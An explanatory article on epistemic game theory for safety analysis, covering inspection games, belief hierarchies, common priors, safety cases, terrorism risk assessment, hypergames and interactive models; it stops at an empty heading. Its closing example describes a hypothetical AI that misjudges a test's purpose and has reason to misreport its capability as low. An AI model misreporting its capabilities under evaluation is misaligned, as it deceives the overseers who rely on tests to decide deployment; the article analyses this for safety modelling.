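# Epistemic games in safety analysis: modelling what each party believes about the other

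## Background: games, beliefs and safety cases

An epistemic game is a model of several agents whose choices affect one another. It includes what each agent wants and what each believes about the others. Safety analysts need such models because some hazards react to safeguards. A bolt corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone monitors it, but a burglar who notices an alarm may try the house next door.

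Suppose an inspector visits a factory to find out whether the operator of a metal press works with the safety guard closed, but the operator believes the inspector has come to measure how many parts the press makes in an hour. The press runs faster with the guard open, so the operator opens it to impress the inspector, who records a serious violation. Conversely, if the operator wrongly expects a guard check and closes the guard for the day, an inspector who came to count parts will record a lower figure than on any ordinary day. In both cases, an observer who knew the machine, the rules and the operator's pay, but not what the operator believed the visit was for, could easily mispredict the operator's behaviour.

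### The inspection as a game

The inspector and the operator are the *parties* (textbooks call them players), the agents whose choices affect whether harm occurs. The *analyst* builds the model and is responsible for the risk estimate, but stands outside the game and need not share either party's beliefs. Each party has a set of *strategies*, the courses of action open to it, and a *utility* function, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies according to how much that party likes the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game in strategic form by its parties, strategies and utility functions alone, with all parties choosing simultaneously.

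Here is the inspection in that form, with illustrative numbers. The operator's utility comes first in each cell, the inspector's second.

| | Inspector checks the guard | Inspector measures output |
|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps the guard closed | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Operator opens the guard | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |

The operator does best by running fast with the guard open while the inspector counts parts, and worst when the inspector finds the guard open. If the operator gives probability *p* to a guard check, keeping the guard closed has an expected utility of 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, and opening it has one of 3(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 1/2. An operator who puts the chance of a guard check at one in five expects 1.2 from keeping the guard closed and 2.4 from opening it, and so opens it. Opening the guard is that operator's *best response*, the choice with the highest expected utility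 against the behaviour the operator expects.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which every party's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. No single pair of actions in the table qualifies. If the inspector always checks the guard, the operator closes it. The inspector then prefers to measure output, so the operator opens the guard again. An equilibrium exists if the parties can randomise. The inspector checks the guard on half of all visits, the operator opens it on a quarter of them, and neither can gain by changing. Theorists dispute what these probabilities mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two readings. Either the party really randomises, or the probabilities describe the other side's uncertainty about what the party will do.

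Under either reading, an analyst who quoted "one in four" for the visit described above would be badly wrong, because the operator who expects a parts count opens the guard every time. Equilibrium requires each party to be right about how the other behaves, and here one party is mistaken.

Epistemic game theory, which became a research programme in the 1980s, starts from the parties' beliefs. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and theorists had been adding criteria, often based on intuition, to pick out the sensible ones. Epistemic game theorists instead asked what parties would choose, given specified beliefs and views of each other's rationality. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that strategic settings need no special concept of rationality, because other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world".

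### Beliefs about beliefs

The operator's first-order belief is about what the inspector will do. The second-order belief covers what the inspector will do together with what the inspector expects the operator to do. The infinite sequence of beliefs built up in this way is the operator's *belief hierarchy*. Theorists usually require the hierarchy to be coherent, meaning that each belief agrees with the one below it on everything they both cover. For example, the first-order and second-order beliefs must agree about what the inspector will do.

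We need the inspector's joint probability over the operator's acts and expectations to tell whether the inspector thinks the operator is rational. Suppose the inspector thinks the operator is equally likely to open the guard or keep it closed, and equally likely to expect a guard check or a parts count. The inspector may believe that the operator keeps the guard closed when expecting a guard check and opens it when expecting a parts count, which would be rational. But the same probabilities also fit the belief that the operator does the reverse, which would be against the operator's own interest.

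A fact is *common knowledge* when it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. If *K(E)* stands for "all parties know *E*", then common knowledge of *E* is *E* ∩ *K(E)* ∩ *K(K(E))* ∩ … Game theorists commonly assume that the parties' rationality is common knowledge, but in the factory even the purpose of the visit is not.

In these models, a party can also know only what is true, but it can believe something false with probability 1. A model that contains only knowledge can therefore represent an operator who is unsure why the inspector has come, but not one who is sure and mistaken, and safety analysis needs to represent both.

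### Harsanyi's types

An endless hierarchy of beliefs is hard to calculate with. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for slow progress in the theory of games whose rules the parties do not fully know. In his example, two competing firms do not know each other's costs or how much the other has found out. Each firm's price depends on what it thinks the rival's costs are, on what it thinks the rival thinks its own costs are, and so on.

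He solved this by putting everything a party privately knows into one variable, the party's *type*, which fixes its utilities and its beliefs about the other parties' types. Other kinds of uncertainty can be modelled the same way. If the inspector does not know whether the operator is able to open the guard, the analyst can treat "unable" as a type for which opening it has a utility so low that the operator would never choose it. Before play begins, chance draws a type for every party from one joint probability distribution. Every party knows the distribution but sees only its own type. This turns uncertainty about which game is being played into uncertainty about the result of a lottery, which game theory already had methods to analyse.

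Suppose head office decides what each visit is for, and a rumour about it reaches the operator. Over ten typical visits the draws come out like this:

| | Operator hears "output" | Operator hears "guard" |
|---|---|---|
| Head office orders a guard check | 1 | 4 |
| Head office orders an output measurement | 4 | 1 |

An operator who hears "output" looks down the first column and puts the chance of a guard check at one in five, so by the calculation above, that operator opens the guard. An inspector with orders to check the guard looks along the first row and expects to find it open one time in five. The table already contains the hierarchy of beliefs, so no one has to write it out. The inspector can use the table to work out what each type of operator believes, what each type believes about inspectors, and so on to any depth.

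Harsanyi left open whether a list of types can hold every hierarchy of beliefs a party might have. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, formally modelled these infinite hierarchies and showed that a party's full hierarchy already determines its beliefs about the other parties' hierarchies. The hierarchy itself can therefore serve as the type, and no further level is necessary. They also showed that a model with finitely many states can approximate any such game, which gives analysts some justification for using a short list of types. Their proof relied on topological assumptions about the underlying spaces, but Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, later proved that a space of all types exists without them.

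### What a common prior rules out

The shared distribution in Harsanyi's lottery is called the *common prior*. Parties with a common prior can still be wrong. In one out of five guard checks in the table, the operator has heard a false rumour and gets caught. But both sides must agree on how often rumours are false, which is a strong assumption for parties who misunderstand each other.

In a variant of the story, head office always announces an output measurement, whatever the visit is for, and the operator believes the announcements. Let *x* be the common prior's probability for the combination "guard check ordered, output measurement announced". After reading the announcement, the operator is certain that no guard check is coming, so *x* must be zero. An inspector with orders to check the guard is certain that the operator has read the false announcement, so *x* must equal the probability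 of a guard check. Both can hold only if guard checks have probability zero. The analyst is trying to model a guard check, so no usable common prior fits these two people, even though there is nothing strange about either of them.

In Part III of the same work (1968), Harsanyi separated "consistent" games, which have an essentially unique common distribution, from "inconsistent" ones, which have none. He credited Reinhard Selten with a version of the model that also covers inconsistent games by treating every possible type as a separate player.

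The usual defence of the common prior is that people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so any difference in their beliefs must come from different information. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995, online 2008), Morris asked why economists who let people have personal utilities are reluctant to let them have personal probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility derives both separately for each person.

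However, Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, showed that the common prior assumption is "essentially irrelevant" to what is true at a particular state, provided that only finitely many levels of belief matter and that the parties' priors rule out the same states. For any such model, one can build another with a common prior and the same beliefs up to the chosen level. The result does not cover the trusting operator, who rules out something the inspector does not.

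If the operator allows even one chance in a thousand that the announcement is false, a common prior exists, and under it guard checks happen on one visit in a thousand. That prior is enough to predict what this operator does today. But if head office in fact orders guard checks on half of all visits, an analyst who took their frequency from the prior would understate it five hundredfold. The analyst can therefore sometimes use a common prior to represent beliefs, but still has to get the real frequencies from somewhere else.

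### Goals, information and rationality

An analyst who predicts the operator's act may be unsure of three things: what the operator wants, what the operator has been able to find out, and how the operator reasons from one to the other. Start from the operator who hears "output" and whom the analyst expects to open the guard. A mistake about any one of the three reverses the prediction:

- Goals: the operator earns a flat wage, so a fast run is worth 1 instead of 3, and opening the guard now has an expected utility of 0.8 against 1.2 for keeping it closed.
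- Information: a colleague at head office has told the operator what the visit is really for, so *p* is 1 and the guard stays closed.
- Rationality: the operator follows the usual morning routine, guard closed, and never works out that opening it would pay.

The inspector sees a closed guard in all three cases. After the inspector leaves, the operator on a flat wage probably keeps it closed, the one who was tipped off may open it that afternoon, and the one acting out of habit keeps it closed until something disturbs the routine.

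Standard Bayesian games, which descend from Harsanyi's model, cover goals and information but not faulty reasoning. By convention, every party maximises expected utility and assumes that the others do too, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the formalism itself does not require this. Models in epistemic game theory allow a party to believe that another will choose irrationally. For safety work, it makes sense to widen "type" accordingly to include how a party reasons, as well as its goals, information and beliefs.

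### Safety cases

The predictions matter because someone may rely on them to declare a system safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) take this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They stress that the argument has to be about outcomes, so a list of standards met or tests run is not enough, and that the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt that following design rules led anyone to think hard about safety, and they are now common in nuclear power and aviation. Critics say that they give false assurance, because a sound case is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety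 cases work, though most practitioners think they do. A safety case for the metal press might cite a year of inspections that found the guard closed, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the operators thought the inspections were for.

### What the term "epistemic game" covers

"Epistemic game" has no single agreed definition, so here it covers models from four traditions. Epistemic game theory is the source of most of the vocabulary above. In a hypergame, each party has its own, possibly mistaken, version of the game. Interactive decision models come from research on artificial agents and include a model of the other agent in one agent's planning problem. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst advises one party and uses what an opponent seems to want and believe to estimate the probability of the opponent's actions.

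The traditions differ on whose uncertainty the probabilities express and on whether the players must be in equilibrium, so a reviewer who sees "epistemic game" in a safety document should find out which tradition the author means. For example, a theorem about Bayesian games with a common prior may not hold for a hypergame without one.

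## Choosing between failure rates, a worst-case opponent and a model of beliefs

Many safety problems do not need an epistemic game. Building one takes a lot of work and a fair amount of guessing about what other people think, so the analyst should first check whether a failure rate or a worst-case calculation would be enough.

### What to fix before modelling

"How dangerous is the metal press?" is too vague a question for any model. The analyst should first write down:

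- the harmful event, for example a crushed hand (an open guard is only a step towards it);
- the period, for example one year of normal work;
- the decision that the estimate serves, for example whether to fit a switch that stops the press when the guard opens, which the factory will do unless the risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year;
- the parties, here the operator, the inspector and perhaps head office;
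- whose uncertainty the probabilities express.

If harm comes in degrees, the event also needs a threshold. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose one for AI agents. They measure an agent's performance, *V*, by the expected reward it brings, according to its designer's preferences. Let *B* be the expected reward if nobody deploys the agent, and *O* the expected reward from a very simple random course of events unrelated to those preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree *η*, a number between 0 and 1, if *V* ≤ *ηO* + (1 − *η*)*B*. In their toy example, *B* is about 7.8 and *O* is 0, so the threshold for *η* = 0.5 is about 3.9. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than *B*, but its performance stays far above such a threshold.

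An epistemic game contains several sets of probabilities, so it is easy to lose track of whose uncertainty each set expresses. The trusting operator's estimate for guard checks predicts that operator's behaviour, but not how often an inspector will come.

Marklund and colleagues evaluate an agent by the designer's prior, or a third party's, and argue against using the agent's own. A prior is the probability distribution held before any evidence comes in. AI researchers often treat it as a set of beliefs that the designer builds into the agent, but that makes it part of the system under evaluation, so it makes little sense to judge the system by it. An agent built to believe that accidents are impossible would look perfectly safe by its own prior. The prior used for evaluation covers uncertainty about the world and about the designer's own preferences, which are hard to write down exactly.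 For a safety case, a third party has the advantage of not needing the system to pass, though it will usually know less about how the system works.

### What each model assumes and misses

| | Fixed failure rate | Worst-case opponent | Model of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Harm occurs at a stable rate | The opponent wants the most harm and knows how to cause it | The opponent pursues its own goals in the light of its beliefs |
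| Needs | Records from similar conditions | Everything the opponent can do, and the harm that could follow | The opponent's goals, information and way of reasoning as well |
| Misses | Reactions to safeguards | Mistakes, and goals other than harm | Beliefs that the analyst never thought of |
| Suffices when | Nothing that causes the harm reacts | Even the worst result meets the target | There is evidence about the beliefs that matter |

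A failure rate is the right way to model the hinges on the guard. It can also work for people, provided that their behaviour does not depend on the safeguard. An operator who sometimes forgets to close the guard may do so at a steady rate, but one who opens it whenever a check seems unlikely will do so more or less often as their expectation of checks changes.

The usual worst-case model is a *zero-sum game*, in which one party's loss is always the other's gain. The analyst looks for the safeguard that leaves the smallest expected loss if the opponent takes the most harmful action. Suppose running the press with the guard open all year carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a crushed hand, and a closed guard prevents the injury. The risk cannot exceed 1 in 5,000, whatever the operators believe about inspections. That limit meets the factory's target, so a belief model would add nothing to the decision.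 If the figure were 1 in 200, the factory would have to show that the guard is open less than a fifth of the time to meet the target, and the operators' beliefs would matter. For vehicles and robots, engineers obtain similar bounds by calculating everywhere another party could physically reach.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that game theory generally produces pessimistic and expensive solutions, because real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating than it assumes. This is a good reason not to treat the worst case as a forecast, but the worst case is still a valid bound unless the opponent can take an action the analyst did not list.

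A worst-case opponent is also a poor description of most misaligned AI. Marklund and colleagues point out that the usual worry is a system that causes a catastrophe as a by-product of pursuing the wrong goal, much as people harm animals by cutting down a rainforest. In their example from the building game Minecraft, a designer with a phobia of spiders dreads a city of spider-shaped buildings. A malicious agent would build that city. Blocks placed at random would hardly ever form a spider, but they would still cause a catastrophe by wiping out whatever the human player had built.

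A belief model can represent such an agent, but the analyst has to estimate at least the opponent's utilities, its probabilities for the outcomes, and its beliefs about what the defender will do. Banks and colleagues count three more quantities to estimate for each further step of reasoning about the other side's reasoning.

Modelling beliefs is worth the effort only if it could change the decision. In *Insider threat modeling*, Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) compared three defences against a malicious employee. They first guessed the employee's choices directly, then used adversarial risk analysis to derive them from the employee's supposed goals and beliefs. With the second method, the best defence changed to software that detects unusual activity and traces where data came from. In another version of the problem, which included workplace culture, security training was the best defence under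 both methods. The inputs were illustrative, so the results are not a basis for choosing a real defence. But they show that an analyst may have to try a simple belief model to find out whether beliefs affect the decision.

### The dispute over terrorism risk assessment

The longest argument about assigning fixed probabilities to the actions of people who react concerns terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk ranking of 28 disease-causing agents to guide biodefence spending. It used *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method that grew out of the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a target or choosing and obtaining a pathogen, and DHS combined these probabilities with simulated consequences.

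DHS asked the National Research Council, which organises scientific advice for the US government, to review the work. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and the treatment of terrorist behaviour. A draft said that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the review committee, explained the objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) using the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of planes as weapons, and multiplying them would have made the attack look negligible. This example is weaker than the principle behind it,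 because any one detailed scenario has a small probability and a risk assessment can add up many of them. The principle matters because probabilities used as inputs stay the same when the defences change.

In its reply to the draft, DHS (2008) denied that it had ignored the adversary's intelligence. The intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decisions before supplying the probabilities, and one committee member had defended this as a possible way to account for them. DHS also argued that the committee's alternatives amounted to worst-case planning, because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling, could not always predict that for a biological attack. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and DHS had no such data. DHS also said that a simpler analysis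 had confirmed 75% to 80% of its rankings, but agreement between two of its own analyses does not show that either predicts what attackers do.

The argument moved to the journals, where DHS's defenders said that estimating an attacker's behaviour was not fundamentally different from estimating natural hazards. They favoured a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the consequences if it does. Louis Anthony Cox had already criticised such methods in papers including *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009). He argued that they ignore correlations between the factors and spread protective spending poorly. Joshi and colleagues cite his *Game Theory and Risk Analysis*, published the same year, on the limits of conventional risk analysis in security.

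The correlations matter because attackers can wait. If a site is badly guarded on half of all days, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time on those days and 10% on the others, the average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who waits for a bad day succeeds 90% of the time.

Brown and Cox (2011) showed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an estimate of an attack's likelihood can be self-defeating. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking and always picks the middle one, the attacks ranked most likely never happen. An estimate can also be self-fulfilling if an attacker who has no idea what will work copies the defender's view of which attack is most likely to succeed.

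Secrecy does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. A conventional analyst would predict plan B and spend the whole budget defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker switches to A, which is undefended. Brown and Cox calculate that concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

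The table below shows the expected deaths calculated from the same figures. The last column is for an attacker who sees the defences, knows which plans will work and wants to kill as many people as possible.

| Defence | Attacker cannot test the plans | Attacker can test plan B | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
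| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 612,000 |

Planning for the worst case leads to a split, which results in 60,000 more expected deaths than concentrating on B if the attacker cannot test anything. The defender can do better with even a rough idea of what the attacker can learn. If *r* is the probability that the attacker can test plan B, and the attacker otherwise cannot test anything, concentrating on B leads to 60,000 + 120,000*r* expected deaths and splitting leads to 120,000 + 24,000*r*. Splitting is better once *r* exceeds 5/8. If the defender cannot estimate *r*, Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which means listing the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss over that list.

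They also observe that an attacker who can test both plans will sometimes give up, since there is a 28% chance that neither would work, and they call this the lowest risk to the defender. That is true if risk is measured by the number of attacks, but not if it is measured by expected deaths. Without any defence, expected deaths rise from 600,000 for an attacker who cannot test to 720,000 for one who can test both, because the informed attacker doesn't waste an attempt on a plan that will fail.

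Past data can mislead in the same way. In another invented example, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. The attacker knows that elite teams carried out most of the A attacks and ordinary members nearly all of the B attacks. Elite teams succeeded in half of their A attacks and ten of their eleven B attacks, while ordinary members succeeded in 5% of their A attacks and 10% of their B attacks. Pushing either group from A to B therefore roughly doubles its success rate, which the defender cannot see from the totals. A real analyst would want more evidence before relying on this, because there are only eleven elite B attacks on record.

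Barry Ezell, one of the defenders, answered that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that toy examples scale up to real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Ezell had also cited a crisis-warning system with an 80% accuracy standard. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that a naive model could nearly meet the standard, largely by repeating past values, while missing every new outbreak of conflict.

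Brown and Cox are right that a single attack probability cannot guide a choice between defences if the choice changes the probability. Experts could partly fix this by estimating a separate probability for each defence, though they would still lack the attacker's private information. DHS was also right that attackers act on the consequences they expect, which may be far from the real ones. This is a reason to model the attacker's beliefs, but the main obstacle is the missing data that DHS complained of.

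### A decision procedure

1. Write down the harmful event, the period, the decision and its target, the parties, and whose uncertainty the probabilities express.
2. Ask whether anyone who can cause or prevent the harm might react to the safeguard or to the estimate. If not, use a failure rate from similar conditions.
3. If someone might, calculate the harm if that party does the worst it is able to do. If the result meets the target, stop there.
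4. If it does not, list the goals and beliefs that the party might plausibly have, and find the best option under each. If the same option always wins and meets the target, choose it.
5. If the answer depends on the party's beliefs, look for evidence about those beliefs and build a model around them. If there is no such evidence, choose the option with the smallest maximum loss over the list, and do not claim that it meets the target unless that maximum does.

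## Writing down the game as each party sees it

When a decision depends on someone's beliefs, the analyst has to write those beliefs down. A single table of actions and payoffs isn't enough if the parties disagree about what those actions and payoffs are. The analyst therefore writes one game for the situation as the analyst understands it and another for each party's understanding of it.

### How to do it, and when to stop

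1. Write the analyst's own game: the parties, what each can do, what each can observe before acting, what each combination of actions leads to, and how much each party likes the result.
2. Write each party's *subjective game* under the same headings, and mark everything that differs from the analyst's.
3. Write what each party believes the other's subjective game to be.
4. Before adding another level, try every plausible way of filling it in. If none of them changes the decision, leave the level out.

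Suppose head office orders a guard check but announces an output measurement, and the inspector does not know about the announcement.

| View | Purpose of the visit | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's game | A guard check that the operator takes for an output measurement | The operator opens the guard and the inspector records a violation |
| Operator's game | Output measurement | A fast run will impress the inspector |
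| Inspector's game | Guard check | A sensible operator will close the guard |
| Operator's view of the inspector's game | Output measurement | The inspector will count parts |
| Inspector's view of the operator's game | Guard check | Only a reckless operator would open the guard |

The operator's game is enough to predict the open guard, and the last row explains the inspector's response. The inspector thinks the operator opened the guard during a guard check the operator knew about, and so recommends replacing the operator. But a new operator would read the same announcements and have the same reason to open the guard, so the factory would do better to fit the switch that stops the press. An analyst who left out the last row might accept the inspector's advice.

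The next level includes what the operator thinks the inspector expects the operator to do. The operator is sure the inspector will count parts whatever the inspector expects, so nothing at this level could change the operator's choice, and the analyst can stop there.

In some games, the predicted action keeps changing however many steps of reasoning the analyst adds. Suppose the inspector can either check the guard or measure output, with the payoffs from the first inspection table. An operator who expects a guard check closes the guard. An operator who thinks the inspector has foreseen this expects an output measurement and opens it. One who thinks the inspector has foreseen that as well expects a check and closes it again. The analyst then needs evidence of how many steps the operator takes, or a safeguard that works whether the operator opens or closes the guard.

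### Hypergames

Peter Bennett introduced the *hypergame* in 1977 to study conflicts in which the sides misread the situation. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) applied the idea to decisions in the oil shipping business.

A hypergame is a set of subjective games. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) writes it as H = (N, {G_i}), where N is the set of parties and G_i is the game as party i sees it. Each G_i has its own list of parties, and its own list of actions and ranking of outcomes for each of them.

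Rankings are easier to obtain than utilities. An analyst may be confident that the operator prefers a fast run to a slow one without knowing by how much. But the analyst needs utilities to calculate how likely a guard check must be before the operator closes the guard. With the utilities in the first inspection table, that probability was one half.

Hypergames have levels. Level 0 is an ordinary game that everyone sees the same way. At level 1, each party has its own view of the game and assumes the others share it. At level 2, at least one party knows that the others may see a different game. At level 3, a party also models what the others believe about each other's games.

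Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate a mismatch with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player, the novice, does not know that scissors is an option. Paper never loses in the novice's game, so the novice plays it. At level 1, the opponent knows all three actions and assumes that the novice does too, so picks one at random and wins a third of the time. At level 2, the opponent knows that the novice is unaware of scissors, so plays it and wins every time. Bennett called this kind of unexpected outcome a *strategic surprise*. His well-known 1979 study with Dando of the fall of France involves a similar gap between the two sides' games.

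A party *underperceives* the game if its version leaves out something real, as the novice's does. It *overperceives* the game if its version includes something that isn't there. In cybersecurity, the most active field of application in the survey, defenders cause overperception on purpose by setting up decoy computers so that the attacker's version of the game contains false targets.

The basic hypergame has no probabilities, but a later version, *hypergame normal form*, adds them for one player. In an example from Trencsenyi and colleagues, a rock-paper-scissors player assigns a probability of 0.5 to the opponent being unable to play scissors, 0.25 to the opponent playing all three actions with slightly uneven frequencies, as people do online, and 0.25 to the opponent playing them equally often. These beliefs imply that the opponent plays rock 41% of the time, paper 42% and scissors 17%.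 If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the best reply is paper, with an expected score of about 0.25.

The player may also worry that the opponent will guess their move. Hypergame normal form represents this worry with a number *g* between 0 and 1, the "fear of being outguessed", which is the weight the player puts on the worst possible result. Always playing paper is then worth 0.25(1 − *g*) − *g*. Once *g* exceeds about 0.2, this falls below zero, the score the player can guarantee by choosing at random. The method makes the analyst's caution explicit but gives no way to find the right value of *g*.

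Early hypergame studies dealt with past or hypothetical conflicts. Explaining a past decision with a misperception is much easier than predicting a decision, because the analyst already knows which misperception would fit. Trencsenyi and colleagues looked for work in which hypergames play a part in how agents themselves reason or act, and kept 49 of 380 search results. They found that practical systems often simplify the hypergame levels or flatten them into a plain set of subjective games.

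### Interactive POMDPs

Parties often learn about each other as they go. A basic hypergame has no rule for how their beliefs change, but an *interactive POMDP* does. It extends the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent acting over time in a world it cannot fully observe. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, the observations it may receive, its rewards, the probability that an action turns one state into another, and the probability of each observation. The agent assigns a probability to every state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation.

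*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) uses a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's door 85% of the time. With one turn left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. If an agent starts out thinking both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger, one growl from the left makes it 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and a second makes it 97% sure.

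If another agent can open doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever one opens, an ordinary POMDP can only treat that agent as noise. If a door opens by chance on one turn in five, two growls from the left leave the listener only 95% sure the tiger is there, because it may have moved between them. But if the other agent has the same payoffs and equally poor hearing, it will not open a door after a single growl, and a listener who works this out can still be 97% sure.

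Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make room for this reasoning by putting models of the other agent into the state. For an agent i that faces an agent j, an *interactive state* is a member of S × M_j, which means a state of the physical world paired with a model of j. There are two kinds of model:

- A *subintentional* model predicts j's actions without assuming that j is rational, for example by giving every action the same probability.
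- An *intentional* model treats j as a rational agent. It contains j's beliefs and a *frame*, which holds j's possible actions and observations, its rewards, and the probabilities that connect actions, states and observations.

An inspector who finds the guard closed could explain it with a subintentional model of an operator who closes it out of habit. The inspector could also use an intentional model of an operator who earns a flat wage, or of one who got a tip-off from head office.

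Beliefs become nested because j's beliefs may be about models of i. To keep the problem finite, the analyst stops at a chosen level of nesting. Agents at level 0 have beliefs only about the physical world and treat everyone else as noise. *AutoToM* (2025), a method for inferring beliefs and goals, writes agent i's level-1 state as (s, b_j,0, g_j), where s is the state of the world, b_j,0 is j's level-0 belief and g_j is j's goal.

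After each turn, agent i updates all the interactive states it considers possible. It uses each model of j to predict what j did, and uses both agents' actions to predict how the world changed. It then works out what j might have observed and updates j's beliefs inside the model. Finally, it gives more weight to the interactive states that made its own latest observation likely.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly see or change another agent's model. The inspector can therefore affect the operator's beliefs only through something the operator observes, such as an announcement.

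An interactive POMDP describes the problem from one agent's point of view. It does not separately represent what is actually true, so an analyst who wants a risk estimate also needs a model of the real situation.

### II-MAIDs

An *incomplete-information multi-agent influence diagram* (II-MAID) can record what each party believes about the other. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) introduced it in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. It extends the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which draws a game as a network of chance events, decisions and utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the party can observe before deciding, and all other arrows show what affects what. Users of an ordinary MAID assume that the diagram is common knowledge among the parties.

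An II-MAID drops that assumption. It consists of a set of parties, a set of *subjective models*, and one member of that set, written S∗, which is the *objective model*. Each subjective model S contains:

- a MAID, which describes the game;
- for each party i, a belief P_i^S, which is a probability distribution over the whole set of subjective models.

P_i^S(S′) is the probability that party i assigns to model S′ if S is the true model. Since S′ also specifies every party's beliefs, a reader can work out beliefs about beliefs to any depth. For example, a reader can find what the inspector thinks the operator believes by identifying the models the inspector considers possible and then looking up the operator's beliefs in each.

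The beliefs have to meet a *coherence condition*:

P_i^S({S′ : P_i^S′ = P_i^S}) = 1 for every party i and every model S.

This means that each party is certain of its own beliefs. For example, an operator who is sure that the visit is an output measurement cannot also give a probability of 10% to a model in which the operator is sure that the visit is a guard check. The condition does not require the beliefs to be true or the parties to know each other's beliefs.

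An ordinary MAID is the special case in which every party gives probability 1 to the objective model, S∗. Foxabbott and colleagues also allow S∗ to be read as what an outside modeller believes about the situation, rather than as the truth. In a safety case that modeller is the analyst, and S∗ can be as wrong as any other model in the set.

An II-MAID can also have a finite depth. At depth 0, a party models all the others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A depth-*k* model includes beliefs about models of depth *k* − 1 or lower. This matches the procedure above, in which the analyst stops adding views once they no longer matter.

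### The evaluation example

Foxabbott and colleagues illustrate the definition with a hypothetical test of an AI system, similar to the factory inspection. A human wants to know whether the AI is honest about its capability, but the AI thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI observes its capability and then reports it as high or low, truthfully or not. The human then decides whether to deploy the AI.

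| | Human's model, which is correct | AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Honesty | Dangerous capability |
| What the human sees before deciding | The true capability and the AI's report | Only the AI's report |
| AI's utility | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |
| Human's utility for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| Human's utility for deploying | 1 if the AI was honest, −5 if it was dishonest | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |

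The AI does not know that the human can see its capability, and it is wrong about what the human cares about. These beliefs give it a reason to report low capability even when its capability is high.

Call the human's model Sᴴ and the AI's model Sᴬ. The objective model S∗ is Sᴴ. To complete the II-MAID, the analyst adds each party's beliefs:

| If the true model is | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
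|---|---|---|
| Sᴴ | Sᴴ | Sᴬ |
| Sᴬ | Sᴬ | Sᴬ |

These two rows contain the whole belief hierarchy. In the true model, Sᴴ, the AI is certain of Sᴬ. In Sᴬ the human is certain of Sᴬ too, so the AI thinks the human shares its view of the test, that the human knows this, and so on. The human, who is certain of Sᴴ, knows all of this about the AI.

The example makes some strong assumptions. Human testers rarely know a system's true capability independently of what it shows them, and they would seldom be certain of what it believes about the test. The example also treats the AI as completely certain, which conveniently limits the number of models to two.

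### Why no common prior fits

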